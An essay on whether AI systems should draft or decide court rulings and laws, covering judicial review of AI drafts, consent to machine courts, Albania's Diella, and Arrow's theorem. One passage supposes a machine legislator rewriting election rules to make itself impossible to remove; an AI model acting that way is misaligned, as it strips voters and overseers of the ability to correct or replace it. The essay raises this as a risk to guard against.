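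The people who run the court decide what happens to the time saved. They can let judges spend it on difficult files, or they can raise the number of cases each judge must finish. If they raise the target to forty a day, a judge has twelve minutes for each case, even if the court's rules require meaningful review.

### Judges who no longer write

Briggs asks whether a judge who only approved an AI's plan and reviewed its draft would still be the human judge the public expects. He also doubts that judges who review work rather than initiate it would develop judicial skills, or even keep them.

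Sales made the same point at greater length in his November speech, reported by Hilborne (2026) in *Sales*. He argued that junior lawyers learn judgment from work that seems dull, such as reading 50 cases until they sense which ones matter, or making bad points and finding out why they are bad. If machines take over research, analysis and writing, he said, judges' "critical faculties will atrophy". Courts would then insist on human checks while removing the training people need to do them.

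Sir Colin Birss, the judge behind the October position statement, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek quotes him explaining that he already knew the answer and "could recognise an answer as being acceptable". He could do so because he had spent decades learning the law without ChatGPT, but someone who becomes a judge in 2046 may never have written a judgment unaided.

Sales suggests protecting parts of legal training in which people must research, draft and reason without AI. He expects that fewer lawyers may be needed, but that some will need much more training to supervise the machines. A reader commenting on Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) objects that juniors should learn to work with the tools they will use, since judging an AI's output takes the same skills as judging any other research.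 The reader assumes that people can acquire those skills just by checking AI output, which Sales doubts.

Neither side has much direct evidence, because judges haven't used LLMs long enough. Some evidence might come from judges whose assistants have written their drafts for years. If those judges are worse at spotting errors than colleagues who write their own judgments, Sales is probably right.

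### What real review would require

The judge should decide before seeing the machine's draft. In areas of law he knows well, Judge Rodriguez of the federal district court in western Texas decides the case and then has AI draft the ruling, according to Minnesota Lawyer. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and then gave a final one. The judge would also have to read the evidence rather than a machine's summary of it, because the summary could determine the judge's decision.

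Deciding before seeing the machine's draft protects a judge from a bad draft but may also make the judge ignore a good one. In another experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people who had already made a prediction changed it in only a minority of cases after seeing a computer's. A court could therefore have a second judge look at the file whenever the first judge and the machine disagree.

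The court would also have to give judges enough time to do this, and set targets that allow for it. If it can't give them enough time for every claim, it would do better to have them review fewer claims properly than sign all of them.

Judges need to be able to depart from the machine's recommendations without suffering for it. China's FaXin system reportedly alerts supervisors when a judge does so. Pressure can also come from outside the court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, American judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their legal authority had not changed, but using it had become riskier. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct rates barely changed.

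Courts should record the judge's first view, the machine's result and the final order in each case. Brazil's courts must log that a judge used AI, but that doesn't show whether the AI changed anything. With all three, an auditor could see how often judges dropped their first view for the machine's result and whether they were right to. These records should go to independent auditors rather than to the judges' supervisors, or judges will learn to record a first view that matches the machine's result.

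Finally, someone has to check which results were correct. In a blind audit, other judges decide a sample of finished cases from the full file without seeing the draft or the outcome. A random sample of 300 claims would be far too small to distinguish 300 errors in 10,000 from 337. But the reviewer in the example changed only 157 results, so auditors could use the log to find and re-examine all of them. They would find that 97 of the changes were mistakes. They would still need to sample the unchanged results to estimate how many errors the reviewer missed, which in the example is 240. In cases that turn on a vague standard, the auditors may also disagree with each other.

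## Which court decisions could be left to a machine?

If judges can't properly check every decision a machine drafts, a court could leave some cases entirely to machines so that judges have time for the others. England and Wales officially rejects this for now. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) commits the courts to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". But several senior judges there have suggested which cases machines might eventually decide alone.

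### Where senior judges would draw the line

As head of civil justice in England and Wales, Sir Geoffrey Vos made the most detailed proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicted that programs would decide many routine cases as reliably as judges do, at first only where both sides agree to it. He wanted human judges to keep final appeals about people's basic rights and the development of the law. He argued that a government may use AI to work out a pension, but that a final court decision is the pensioner's last chance to challenge the result. He would therefore let people give up a human judge only with fully informed consent, and only after careful debate and legislation.

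Vos suggested in August, in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (Vos, 2026), that machines might start with decisions that are mostly calculation, such as damages for personal injury or the value of a minority shareholder's shares. He had already cited support from the Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, which recommends considering algorithms for compensation claims. It considers setting damages largely mechanical once a program has every relevant recent court decision.

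Lord Briggs starts from what is at stake for the losing party. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle bought on eBay, but would want a human to decide a case that threatens someone's liberty, home, access to their children or solvency. He expects the threshold to be hard to define and to shift over time. In his November speech, Lord Sales said he might eventually accept automated rulings in low-value civil disputes, especially where both sides consent.

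These proposals conflict more than they seem to. For example, someone paralysed in a road accident may claim millions for lifelong care. Vos and the Club des Juristes see calculating the award as a natural early job for a machine, but Briggs probably would not, because too low an award could ruin the claimant. The calculation is also less mechanical than the Club suggests, since the parties' experts may disagree about how long the claimant will live and how much care they need.

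Others reject dividing cases between judges and machines at all. Lord Sumption thinks AI should never displace human judging, according to Scottish Legal News. Lady Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, would divide tasks instead. Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) quotes her telling peers that AI would be "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art".

### Five cases

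These proposals and the objections to machine judges suggest six criteria. A machine decision is easier to justify if:

- the loser has little at stake
- the law leaves little to discretion or to vague standards
- the parties agree on the facts
- both sides consent
- somebody can undo a mistake
- the loser can appeal to a human.

Discretion is hard to measure. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a study by Dhami and Ayton, who found that simple decision trees with only a few cues accurately modelled British bail decisions. Work that the law treats as discretionary may therefore be fairly routine in practice. But this doesn't prove that a machine should do it, because the judges may have been ignoring things they should have considered. A better test, which the paper also proposes, is whether the data available to train an algorithm lack highly relevant information, including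 morally relevant information. If they do, a judge should look at the individual case.

| | Stakes | Discretion or vague standards | Disputed facts | Consent | Can someone undo a mistake? | Appeal to a human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking fine | Low | Almost none | Usually few | Nobody asks the driver | Yes, with a refund | Easy to offer |
| Faulty kettle | Low | A little | Often | Both sides could agree | Yes, with a refund | Costs more than the kettle |
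| Eviction for unpaid rent | High | Depends on the law | Some, mostly in bank records | The tenant may feel forced | Not once someone else moves in | Useful only before the eviction |
| Custody dispute | Very high | A lot | Many | The parents can agree, but a young child can't | Not the lost years | Possible, but slow |
| Novel constitutional claim | High, for everyone | A lot | Often few | The parties can't agree for everyone else | Only by a later ruling or amendment | Vos would require one |

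The parking fine meets every criterion except consent. If consent were always necessary, a judge would have to hear every contested fine, while two shareholders could agree to have a machine value a company worth millions. For a small fine, the right to take the case to a human afterwards seems enough to replace consent.

In the kettle dispute, the buyer says it never worked and the seller says the buyer dropped it. Disputed facts are a reason not to use a machine, since researchers have hardly tested machines on them. But a judge would have little evidence beyond two people's word and a photograph, and a hearing would cost more than the kettle. With so little at stake, a machine should probably decide this case. According to Vos, eBay handles 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. But eBay isn't a court, and in England a buyer who loses an eBay dispute can still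 sue.

English courts would also need better records before a machine could decide such cases. TLT's *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026) reports that the courts still handle more than eight million paper forms a year. A claim can drop out of the main online system for money claims just because it has more than one defendant without a lawyer.

The criteria conflict most in eviction cases. If the law requires a court to evict any tenant who owes three months' rent, the court has no discretion, and the evidence is mostly payments, which machines add up well. But the tenant could lose their home. Vos thinks AI is ideally suited to sorting out payment data in rent disputes, but Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes* reports that he left open whether a machine should decide if people can stay in their homes.

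Under this law, the calculation of the debt decides the case. If a machine calculates the debt and a judge decides on the eviction, the judge contributes nothing of substance unless he or she can reopen the calculation. For example, if the rent is €900 a month, the threshold is €2,700. A tenant whose records show a debt of €2,750 loses the flat, but if the landlord credited one of the tenant's payments, for €100, to a neighbour, the true debt is €2,650 and the tenant stays.

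In custody disputes, most of the criteria favour a judge. A related English case, in which a council sought care orders for three children, shows how much can depend on questioning a witness. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) describes how an independent social worker submitted reports that still contained comments from Microsoft's Copilot, including a remark that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. She explained in the witness box that AI had generated one entire report from her notes. The judge gave her evidence little weight, partly because it lacked rigour. A machine might have detected the stray comments, but a court that decided on documents alone would not have heard her explanation.

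Delay can do permanent damage too. A child whose case waits 18 months for a judge spends that time in whatever arrangement existed at the start. A quick temporary order from a machine might sometimes be less harmful than waiting, but only if a judge soon considered the case afresh.

The constitutional claim might be about whether a protection for private "correspondence", written in 1950, covers conversations with a chatbot. The parties may agree on all the facts, and the arguments are in writing, which suits an LLM. The best reason to keep a judge here is that the ruling would bind millions of people who were not in court.

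Which decisions a machine could make therefore depends largely on how a court combines the criteria. If failing any one criterion rules out a machine, even the parking fine needs a judge. If the court just counts how many criteria a case meets, an eviction under a fixed rule could go to a machine, because clear evidence and a right of appeal would offset the loss of a home. It makes more sense to let serious and irreversible harm rule out a machine on its own, and to weigh the other criteria against each other.

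### Is consent free when the judge takes two years?

Vos's argument relies heavily on litigants' consent. He expects them to choose a machine that decides in minutes over a judge who takes "months or years", as he put it in the Lehane lecture.

Suppose the decorator can have a machine's decision tonight or a judge's in two years, and believes the chance of winning the €1,800 is 80% with the judge and 65% with the machine. The expected award is then €1,440 with the judge and €1,170 with the machine. A decorator with savings can wait for the judge, but one who has to pay rent this month will choose the machine, despite believing that it is less likely to give the right answer.

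Banning the machine wouldn't help that decorator, who would only lose the faster option. People often accept a worse deal because it is quicker, and the law normally holds them to it. But here the state provides both options. If a ministry saves money on every case the machine takes, it has a reason to let the queue for judges grow, and a longer queue will lead more people to consent to the machine. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing "within a reasonable time", so a long enough queue is itself a breach, and someone who gives up a judge to escape it hasn't made a free choice.

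A parliament could allow machine decisions only in courts where a judge is available within, say, six months. Consent would then mean more, because people could refuse the machine without facing a long wait. But the courts with the longest queues, which need the machine most, could not use it.

The other side also has to agree. A café owner who expects to lose can refuse the machine and keep the money for two more years. A large retailer could put its customers' consent into terms that few of them read. A court could prevent this by accepting consent only after a dispute has begun. Vos insists that people should give up a human judge "with their eyes open", but he also predicts that their acceptance will "rapidly become automatic". If that happens, requiring consent will no longer protect people much.

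### The machine for the poor and the judge for the rich?

In his February speech *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), Vos argued that justice must be equally available to everyone. Machines could help the many people who now get no decision at all, but they could also create a cheap court for the poor and a better one for everyone else.

Much depends on how the law defines a small case. A rule that sent every claim below €5,000 to a machine would treat the decorator, for whom €1,800 may be a month's income, the same as companies that would barely notice the loss. Briggs's test of financial ruin is fairer because it could send a struggling café owner's case to a judge and a supermarket chain's case over the same debt to a machine. But the court would have to examine people's finances before deciding whether a judge or a machine should hear the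 case.

A right of appeal may not close the gap. *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes a tiered system in which AI decides low-level cases and a human reviewer hears appeals. Losers who have a lawyer, or time to write an appeal, would be more likely to reach the human. Making appeals free and simple would help but would also bring back some of the queue. If machines decided 1.5 million small claims a year and losers appealed 5% of them, people would have to decide 75,000 appeals. Vos himself asks whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

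AI can also help poorer litigants without deciding their cases. According to Legal Cheek, many judges told Lady Carr that submissions from people without lawyers are shorter and easier to follow when AI has helped to write them. This narrows the gap between those who can afford a lawyer and those who can't. It doesn't shorten the queue of cases, and may lengthen it by making claims easier to bring.

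A machine court isn't necessarily second-rate. Construction companies can already choose the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, and a human arbitrator issues the award. The greater danger is a machine court that only poor people have to use, because ministers, journalists and large companies would seldom experience its mistakes.

### Who would make new precedent?

Vos wants humans to develop the law, but they can do so only if the right cases reach them. Important cases often look ordinary at first. In 1928 May Donoghue, a Scottish shop assistant, fell ill after drinking ginger beer that she said contained a snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with the seller or the manufacturer, and most earlier cases were against her. In 1932 the House of Lords decided by three to two that manufacturers owe consumers a duty of care. Much of the modern law of negligence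 developed from that ruling.

A model trained on the earlier cases might well have rejected Donoghue's claim, and few people would have called that a malfunction. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes using a model to check whether a judge's decision is a plausible extrapolation of precedent. This check could expose a judge who misapplies the law to suit private aims, but it might also have marked the Donoghue ruling as an error.

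In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) asks whether law made by artificial systems can have the legitimacy of law made by people. He calls this the "hard" problem because, unlike accuracy or transparency, it may have no solution that anyone can yet imagine. A parliament would not necessarily avoid the problem by providing that a machine's rulings never bind later courts, because the rulings could still become, in practice, law that no legislator or judge had made. For example, if the machine rejected 50,000 claims about kettles with limescale, sellers would stop offering refunds for such kettles.

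One remedy would be to send one in fifty routine cases, chosen at random, to judges and make the machine follow their rulings. Judges would keep seeing ordinary disputes, and the court could compare their results with the machine's. But a random sample would miss most rare cases. Donoghue v Stevenson would have had a 98% chance of staying with the machine. The court would also need to let the losing party argue that the law itself should change, which is hard to do without a lawyer.

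### How machine courts could change what people want

A division of decisions between judges and machines that suits people today may not last, because using machines could change what people think justice is. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) distinguishes "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", which favours applying standard rules the same way to everyone. Courts mix the two, and Re and Solow-Niederman argue that AI will push the mix towards codified justice.

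Courts adopt machines where rules are clear, because codified justice is cheaper to automate and machines seem impartial. As people get used to fast and uniform results, a judge's discretion starts to look slow and arbitrary. Legislators then rewrite vague laws so that machines can apply them, which lets courts automate more decisions.

Re and Solow-Niederman give the example of a law under which a killing is murder only if the killer had a "malignant heart". If machines could decide most criminal cases from measurable data, arguing about whether a killer had such a heart would seem inefficient and distracting. A legislature might then replace that requirement with facts a machine can measure, without anyone having decided that the moral question didn't matter.

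Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applies the theory to football. Video evidence generally settles whether a team has scored, but it is only advisory for penalties and sendings-off, where fans expect fairness as well as accuracy. Judges propose similar divisions of labour for courts. The review suggests that video may still push the referee's discretionary decisions towards uniform rules.

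The theory is plausible, but it is a prediction, and Re and Solow-Niederman don't treat the shift as inevitable. Demand for uniformity also existed long before AI judges. Their own examples include federal sentencing guidelines and the tables American officials use to decide disability benefits. They wrote before LLMs could discuss the particular circumstances of a case, and a future model that balanced rules against fairness well might make individual judgment cheaper. Re and Solow-Niederman consider building equity into the machines, but they think the most promising single response is for government to do more to shape the market for AI judges.

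If they are right, movement in Briggs's threshold will be hard to interpret. Suppose people in 2046 are happy for machines to decide custody. Machines may have become better at it, or people may have forgotten what a good judge used to offer. An opinion poll couldn't distinguish these explanations.

### Briggs's "democratic question"

Briggs thinks the people, and taxpayers in particular, should decide whether to replace judges with robots, because judges have an obvious interest in the answer and taxpayers have to pay their salaries. He still urges judges to work out which human qualities are irreplaceable and to "sell them to the public". His account of what taxpayers want is a guess, based on discussions during his review of the civil courts ten years earlier.

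Putting taxpayers in charge makes cost a prominent concern. In a lecture reported in Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence*, Dame Victoria Sharp warned that if courts design, buy and evaluate AI mainly to save money, managers' aims may override the judiciary's constitutional role. Lord Reed, president of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI in the courts could threaten public trust as much as populism does, according to Botsford's *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* (2026).

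If nobody settles which decisions can be left to a machine, individual judges will decide for themselves. *AI Jurisprudence* criticises American courts for leaving the use of AI to judges who often don't understand it and have no formal guidance. Even where judges have guidance, Vos thinks some will probably use LLMs in ways it doesn't allow.

The main problem with letting voters decide is that most of them don't expect to face prison, deportation or eviction. They might readily vote to save money by having a machine decide the cases of prisoners and asylum seekers, many of whom can't vote. Rights exist partly to protect people from such majorities. Taxpayers aren't entitled to give up a litigant's right to a judge, even though the litigant may choose to do so.

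The public can reasonably decide how many judges to pay for and whether a machine should settle minor consumer disputes, such as one about a kettle, but it shouldn't be able to remove the minimum that a fair trial requires. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, judges have the final word on whether that minimum includes a human, and they have an interest in the answer. A parliament could reduce this conflict of interest by setting a generous minimum itself and applying the same rule to everyone. If it let a machine decide a benefit claimant's €2,000 dispute with the state, it would also have to let one decide a company director's €2,000 tax dispute.

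## Should legislators be replaced by machines?

A parliament can decide how much court work to give to machines, but people still cast the votes in parliament. Even Kieffaber's imaginary republic, which has no judges, keeps human legislators. Machines have begun to write laws and regulations, and one government has given a machine a minister's title, but in each case people held the vote or the power that made the result binding.

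### Laws and rules that a machine drafted

In 2023 Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil, passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Councillor Ramiro Rosário wanted to stop the city from charging residents for a new water meter when someone stole the old one. The Independent reports that he gave ChatGPT's text to his 35 colleagues without changing a word or telling them where it came from. They approved it unanimously and the mayor signed it, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). Rosário then revealed that ChatGPT had written the text from his 289-character request.

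The councillors voted on the ordinance, so it is as valid as one drafted by a lobbyist or staff member. But ChatGPT had added its own suggestions to Rosário's short request, and his colleagues didn't know they might need to check for them. The case is also a weak test of machine lawmaking. Rosário wants to replace politicians with computers, and To Vima reports that he deliberately picked a boring proposal that would pass easily. A unanimous vote on stolen water meters doesn't show how a model would handle a controversial law.

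The United Arab Emirates has a much larger plan, a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem" that its cabinet approved in April 2025 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). The system is meant to connect legislation with court rulings, government services and public opinion, find gaps in the law, and propose drafts for specialists to review. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that the system was still in development on 20 November 2026, and that the government hoped to release it in 2027 and make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

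A UAE government white paper describes AI as an assistant to legislators and keeps humans as the decision-makers "at every critical point", according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). But few of these decision-makers answer to voters. The cabinet drafts federal laws, and the rulers of the seven emirates ratify them. The Federal National Council debates the drafts, but voters choose only half of its 40 members, and the rulers can enact a law over its objections. The Emirati system may therefore keep human lawmakers without giving the public any way to remove them. Officials would receive the public's opinions as data, which they can weigh as they like.

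The US Department of Transportation has planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. According to meeting notes obtained by ProPublica, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said, "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ." He wanted rules that were "good enough", and added, "We're flooding the zone."

Officials issue these regulations without a vote, using power that Congress has delegated to them. For most rules, the department must first publish a draft and consider the public's comments, and a court can strike down a rule that the department hasn't adequately justified. AI could make public comment a weaker check without replacing any official. If AI helped the department publish five times as many drafts, an airline could pay people to read them all, but a small group representing passengers would probably miss most of them.

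### What became of Albania's AI minister

Albania's Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence and a role in public procurement. A minister belongs to the executive, so even a real appointment would not have given Diella a vote in parliament. Human members of parliament approved the cabinet after a session that included a recorded video in which Diella's avatar promised to make decisions free of prejudice and corruption.

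A year later, Diella's role in procurement was still unclear. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* cites a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigation in which the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development. Her colleagues had only just finished writing its technical specifications. The government had never named anyone who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

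By then prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The officials have not been convicted. The contract to develop Diella isn't among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone used Diella to commit fraud. But if the accusations are true, they show that software that can't be bribed does little to prevent corruption when the people who run it are corrupt.

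Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that the actor Anila Bisha is suing the government for using her image and voice for Diella without her consent. The government denies misusing them.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that mentioned Diella, Albania's so-called AI minister. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, the judges found that the decrees had never made Diella a member of the cabinet and had only given the prime minister responsibility for setting it up and running it. The judges described Diella as a platform without legal personality.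 They held that using a tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds the power stays accountable for whatever the tool does.

The court said this without deciding the merits, because it held that the decrees weren't general rules it could review and that the members lacked standing. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted the court to decide the merits and hold that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. They also rejected the view that Diella's title was only a matter of image. The majority and the dissenters agreed that a machine can't exercise a minister's powers, but disagreed about whether the court should stop a government from pretending that one does.

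In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him promising that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents under the new model, and Diella will keep a file on each business so that bidders don't have to collect their papers again. This might be useful, but most of it is clerical work.

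### Candidates who promised to obey a machine

Several people have run for office promising to let an AI system make or guide their decisions. Michihito Matsuda came third in the 2018 election for mayor of Tama, in Tokyo, after promising that AI would guide the city's policies. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and said he would leave every decision to a chatbot called VIC. He won 327 votes. The same year Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood for the British Parliament as "AI Steve". A chatbot would have collected local people's views, volunteers would have screened the resulting policies, and Endacott would have voted accordingly. He won 179 votes.

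If any of them had won, a human would have held the office and could have broken the promise. Germany's constitution frees members of parliament from all orders and instructions, so a German member who had promised to follow a model could lawfully ignore it in any vote. Voters could punish the member for breaking the promise or for keeping it, but they would have nobody to punish if the model itself held the seat.

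### Why a parliament's question may have no correct answer

A legislature decides what the standard will be, while a judge applies one that already exists. In the café case, the contract and the law were in place before the paint peeled. People may disagree about whether the decorator took reasonable care, but they are arguing about the same standard.

Suppose a town council is considering a cut in the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h. A model predicts that the lower limit would prevent two deaths and add a million hours of driving each year. Researchers could later check both predictions, and a good model might predict better than any councillor. But they could not measure whether preventing two deaths was worth a million extra hours of driving. Some philosophers think that such questions have true answers. Even if they are right, there is no agreed test of whether a machine has given one.

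Judging and legislating overlap somewhat. The judges who decided for May Donoghue chose a new rule about what manufacturers owe to consumers, partly on the basis of values. But they had to explain how the rule fitted earlier cases, while a parliament may abolish a rule simply because most of its members dislike it. This is why Moor, Huq and Coglianese, who are all fairly open to machine decisions, each make an exception for basic values.

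A machine might still have to choose values even if it collected everybody's preferences and tried to follow them, because there may be no single thing that the public wants. For example, three equally large groups of voters might disagree about how to spend a budget surplus.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | Judges | Nurses | Tax cut |
| Group B | Nurses | Tax cut | Judges |
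| Group C | Tax cut | Judges | Nurses |

Groups A and C prefer judges to nurses, so judges win that vote by two to one. Nurses beat the tax cut by the same margin, and the tax cut beats judges. Whatever the machine chooses, two thirds of the voters would prefer another option. If it first compares judges with nurses and then puts the winner against the tax cut, the tax cut wins. If it starts with nurses against the tax cut, nurses win and then lose to judges.

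The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Arrow showed that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must rank it higher. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may always get their way.

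A machine that knew every citizen's preferences perfectly would therefore still need a rule for combining them, and in close cases who wins would depend on the rule. Human parliaments face the same difficulty and deal with it through bargaining, party discipline and control of the agenda. These methods can be ugly, but voters can find out who set the agenda and vote against them.

### Could people choose the goals and leave the rest to a machine?

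Legislators often vote on bills they haven't read, about subjects they don't understand, while thinking of the next election or a donor. A machine would have no career to protect, and it could read every page, compare the bill with every related statute, and estimate its effects 30 years ahead.

The Norwegian scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra makes the most careful version of this argument in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). He assumes for the sake of argument that AI has become better than people at forming policy, and considers five objections from political theory, about people's nature as political beings, participation, the machine's lack of morality, transparency and accountability. He concludes that these objections don't rule out government by AI, as long as people still control society's direction and fundamental goals and have ways to control the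 system and a backup if it fails.

Sætra's proposal is attractive because it seems to give citizens and machines the jobs they each do best. Citizens would say what kind of society they want, and the machine would work out how to achieve it. This could improve participation, since people might find it easier to debate goals than the details of a pensions bill.

General goals don't settle the choices that legislators fight over. Suppose citizens tell the machine to reduce child poverty while protecting pensioners. It finds one policy that lifts 100,000 children out of poverty but cuts pensions by 2%, and another that lifts 60,000 out of poverty and leaves pensions alone. Both arguably serve the goals. To choose between them, someone has to decide how much a pensioner's income matters compared with a child's.

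People don't really control the goals if the machine decides the trade-offs, but if citizens have to decide thousands of them, they are doing the legislature's work. A reasonable compromise would be for the machine to work out the options and their likely effects, and for elected legislators to choose among them. That would use much of the competence Sætra hopes for, but the machine would advise legislators rather than replace them.

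The argument from corruption has a similar limit, because the people who control a machine legislator can corrupt its decisions, as they can with a machine judge. The accusations against Albania's AKSHI suggest that a government with a serious corruption problem can't assume its technology agency is free of it.

### Authorisation and removal

Whether machines should replace legislators depends on why democracy is valuable. Theodore Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician* (2024), observes that proposals for bringing AI into politics rest on different assumptions about the value of democracy, and that choosing well among them requires examining those assumptions. Someone who values elections only because they tend to produce good laws should want to replace legislators as soon as a machine reliably makes better laws, but people who value elections for letting them govern themselves as equals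 would still have a reason to refuse.

Voters could authorise a machine to legislate, which would address the obvious democratic objection that nobody had chosen it. A country could hold a referendum on whether to give its parliament's power to a model for four years, and then hold an election in which several models competed. Voters could read each model's record and remove one they disliked. Such elections would largely solve the problems of authorisation and removal, though these are not the only objections to machine lawmakers.

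If a machine made the laws, elections would have to be protected from it, since a lawmaker that can rewrite the election rules can make itself impossible to remove. Human legislators abuse the same power when they redraw constituencies or close polling stations. A constitution could reserve election law for people. But many other laws affect whether an election is free, including those on broadcasting, policing and protest, so the list of subjects the machine couldn't legislate on would grow quickly.

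The threat of removal would also work differently on a machine legislator. A senator who fears losing her seat may listen to angry constituents before the next election. A model wouldn't fear being replaced, though the threat might influence the company that trains it. Voters could still remove a bad machine legislator, but they might have to wait four years to influence it.

Elections aren't the only way to choose legitimate lawmakers, however. In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore defends assemblies of ordinary citizens chosen by lottery. Voters don't choose the members and can't remove them. If such an assembly can make law legitimately, the fact that a machine is unelected can't be a decisive objection to it. But unlike a machine, the assembly's members belong to the public for which they decide and will have to live under the laws they make.

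#### Can a machine act in the public's name?

In *Can AI-Based Decisions be Genuinely Public?* (2024), Alon Harel and Gadi Perl argue that public institutions must make decisions in the name of the citizens, and that a decision by an AI system can't be made in their name, however good it is. On this view, an excellent tax law from a machine would be like good advice from a foreign government, which the citizens might be wise to follow even though they had not made it themselves.

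Porto Alegre's ordinance would probably survive this objection, because the councillors voted for it themselves, although they didn't know who or what had written it. Cases are harder when the public decides in advance to accept whatever a machine produces. Britain's state pension usually rises each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%. No legislator picks the figure, but few people would deny that the increase is the public's decision, because elected politicians chose the formula and knew roughly what it would do.

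A general-purpose lawmaker differs from a pension formula because nobody who votes to install it can know what it will enact. A parliament that adopts the formula has made a decision about pensions, but if it gives a model the power to make any law, it leaves most of the decisions to the model. If this is the right way to understand Harel and Perl's objection, it grows stronger as the machine's choices become broader and harder to foresee, and a formula with three numbers raises almost no concern.

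A defender of machine lawmakers could reply that voters can't foresee what human politicians will do either, since governments face wars and pandemics that no manifesto mentioned. That is true, but people don't normally deny that an elected politician's unexpected decisions are public decisions, because the politician is a member of the public who holds an office in its name. Harel and Perl's argument therefore depends on the claim that only a person can hold such an office. Better laws won't persuade people who accept this claim to support machine legislators, though people who care only about the quality of laws will see no reason to accept it.

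### An agent for every voter

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies and collective decisions, has proposed giving every citizen a software agent that would vote as that citizen would, which might avoid this dispute. He argued in his 2018 talk *A bold idea to replace politicians* that voters lack the time to follow every bill, so they hand all their choices to a representative who agrees with them on only some issues.

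A citizen would first decide what information to give the agent, such as answers to a questionnaire or a reading history, and then choose an algorithm from an open marketplace to predict their view of each bill. Cautious people could approve every vote before the agent cast it, and others could let it vote automatically. A country of 50 million adults would in effect have a parliament of 50 million members. Hidalgo didn't expect this to happen soon and wanted people to try it on a small scale first.

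These agents largely avoid the objections about authorisation and removal. Each citizen authorises one agent to cast one vote, and can correct the agent or switch it off the same day. That is far more control than anyone has over a member of parliament. Whether the agents represent people well depends partly on how accurately they predict what those people would choose.

In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024), Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested whether LLMs could predict people's political preferences. They collected Brazilians' preferences among proposals from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, trained LLMs on some of each person's choices, and had them predict the others. The models were right 69–76% of the time. This was more accurate than assuming that people always prefer proposals from the candidate on their own side, so the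 models had picked up some views that cross party lines. The models were more accurate for liberal and university-educated participants. Newer models would probably be more accurate on average, but a gap between groups would still matter.

On a yes-or-no question, an agent that is right with probability *a* adds *a* votes to its owner's side on average and 1 − *a* votes to the other side. Its net contribution is therefore

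*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1.

An agent that is right 80% of the time contributes 0.6 of a vote, and one that is right 65% of the time contributes 0.3. If agents were right 80% of the time for graduates and 65% for everyone else, a graduate would have twice the influence of another voter, even though each legally had one vote.

Such errors can reverse a result. Suppose 52% of citizens support a bill, and the agents correctly predict the views of 80% of its opponents but only 70% of its supporters. The share of votes in favour is then 0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20, or 46%, and the bill fails. Citizens who checked their agents would correct some of these mistakes. But if the agents cast 500 votes a year and each took two minutes to check, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours, and people with less free time would probably check fewer.

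#### Would a perfect prediction be a vote?

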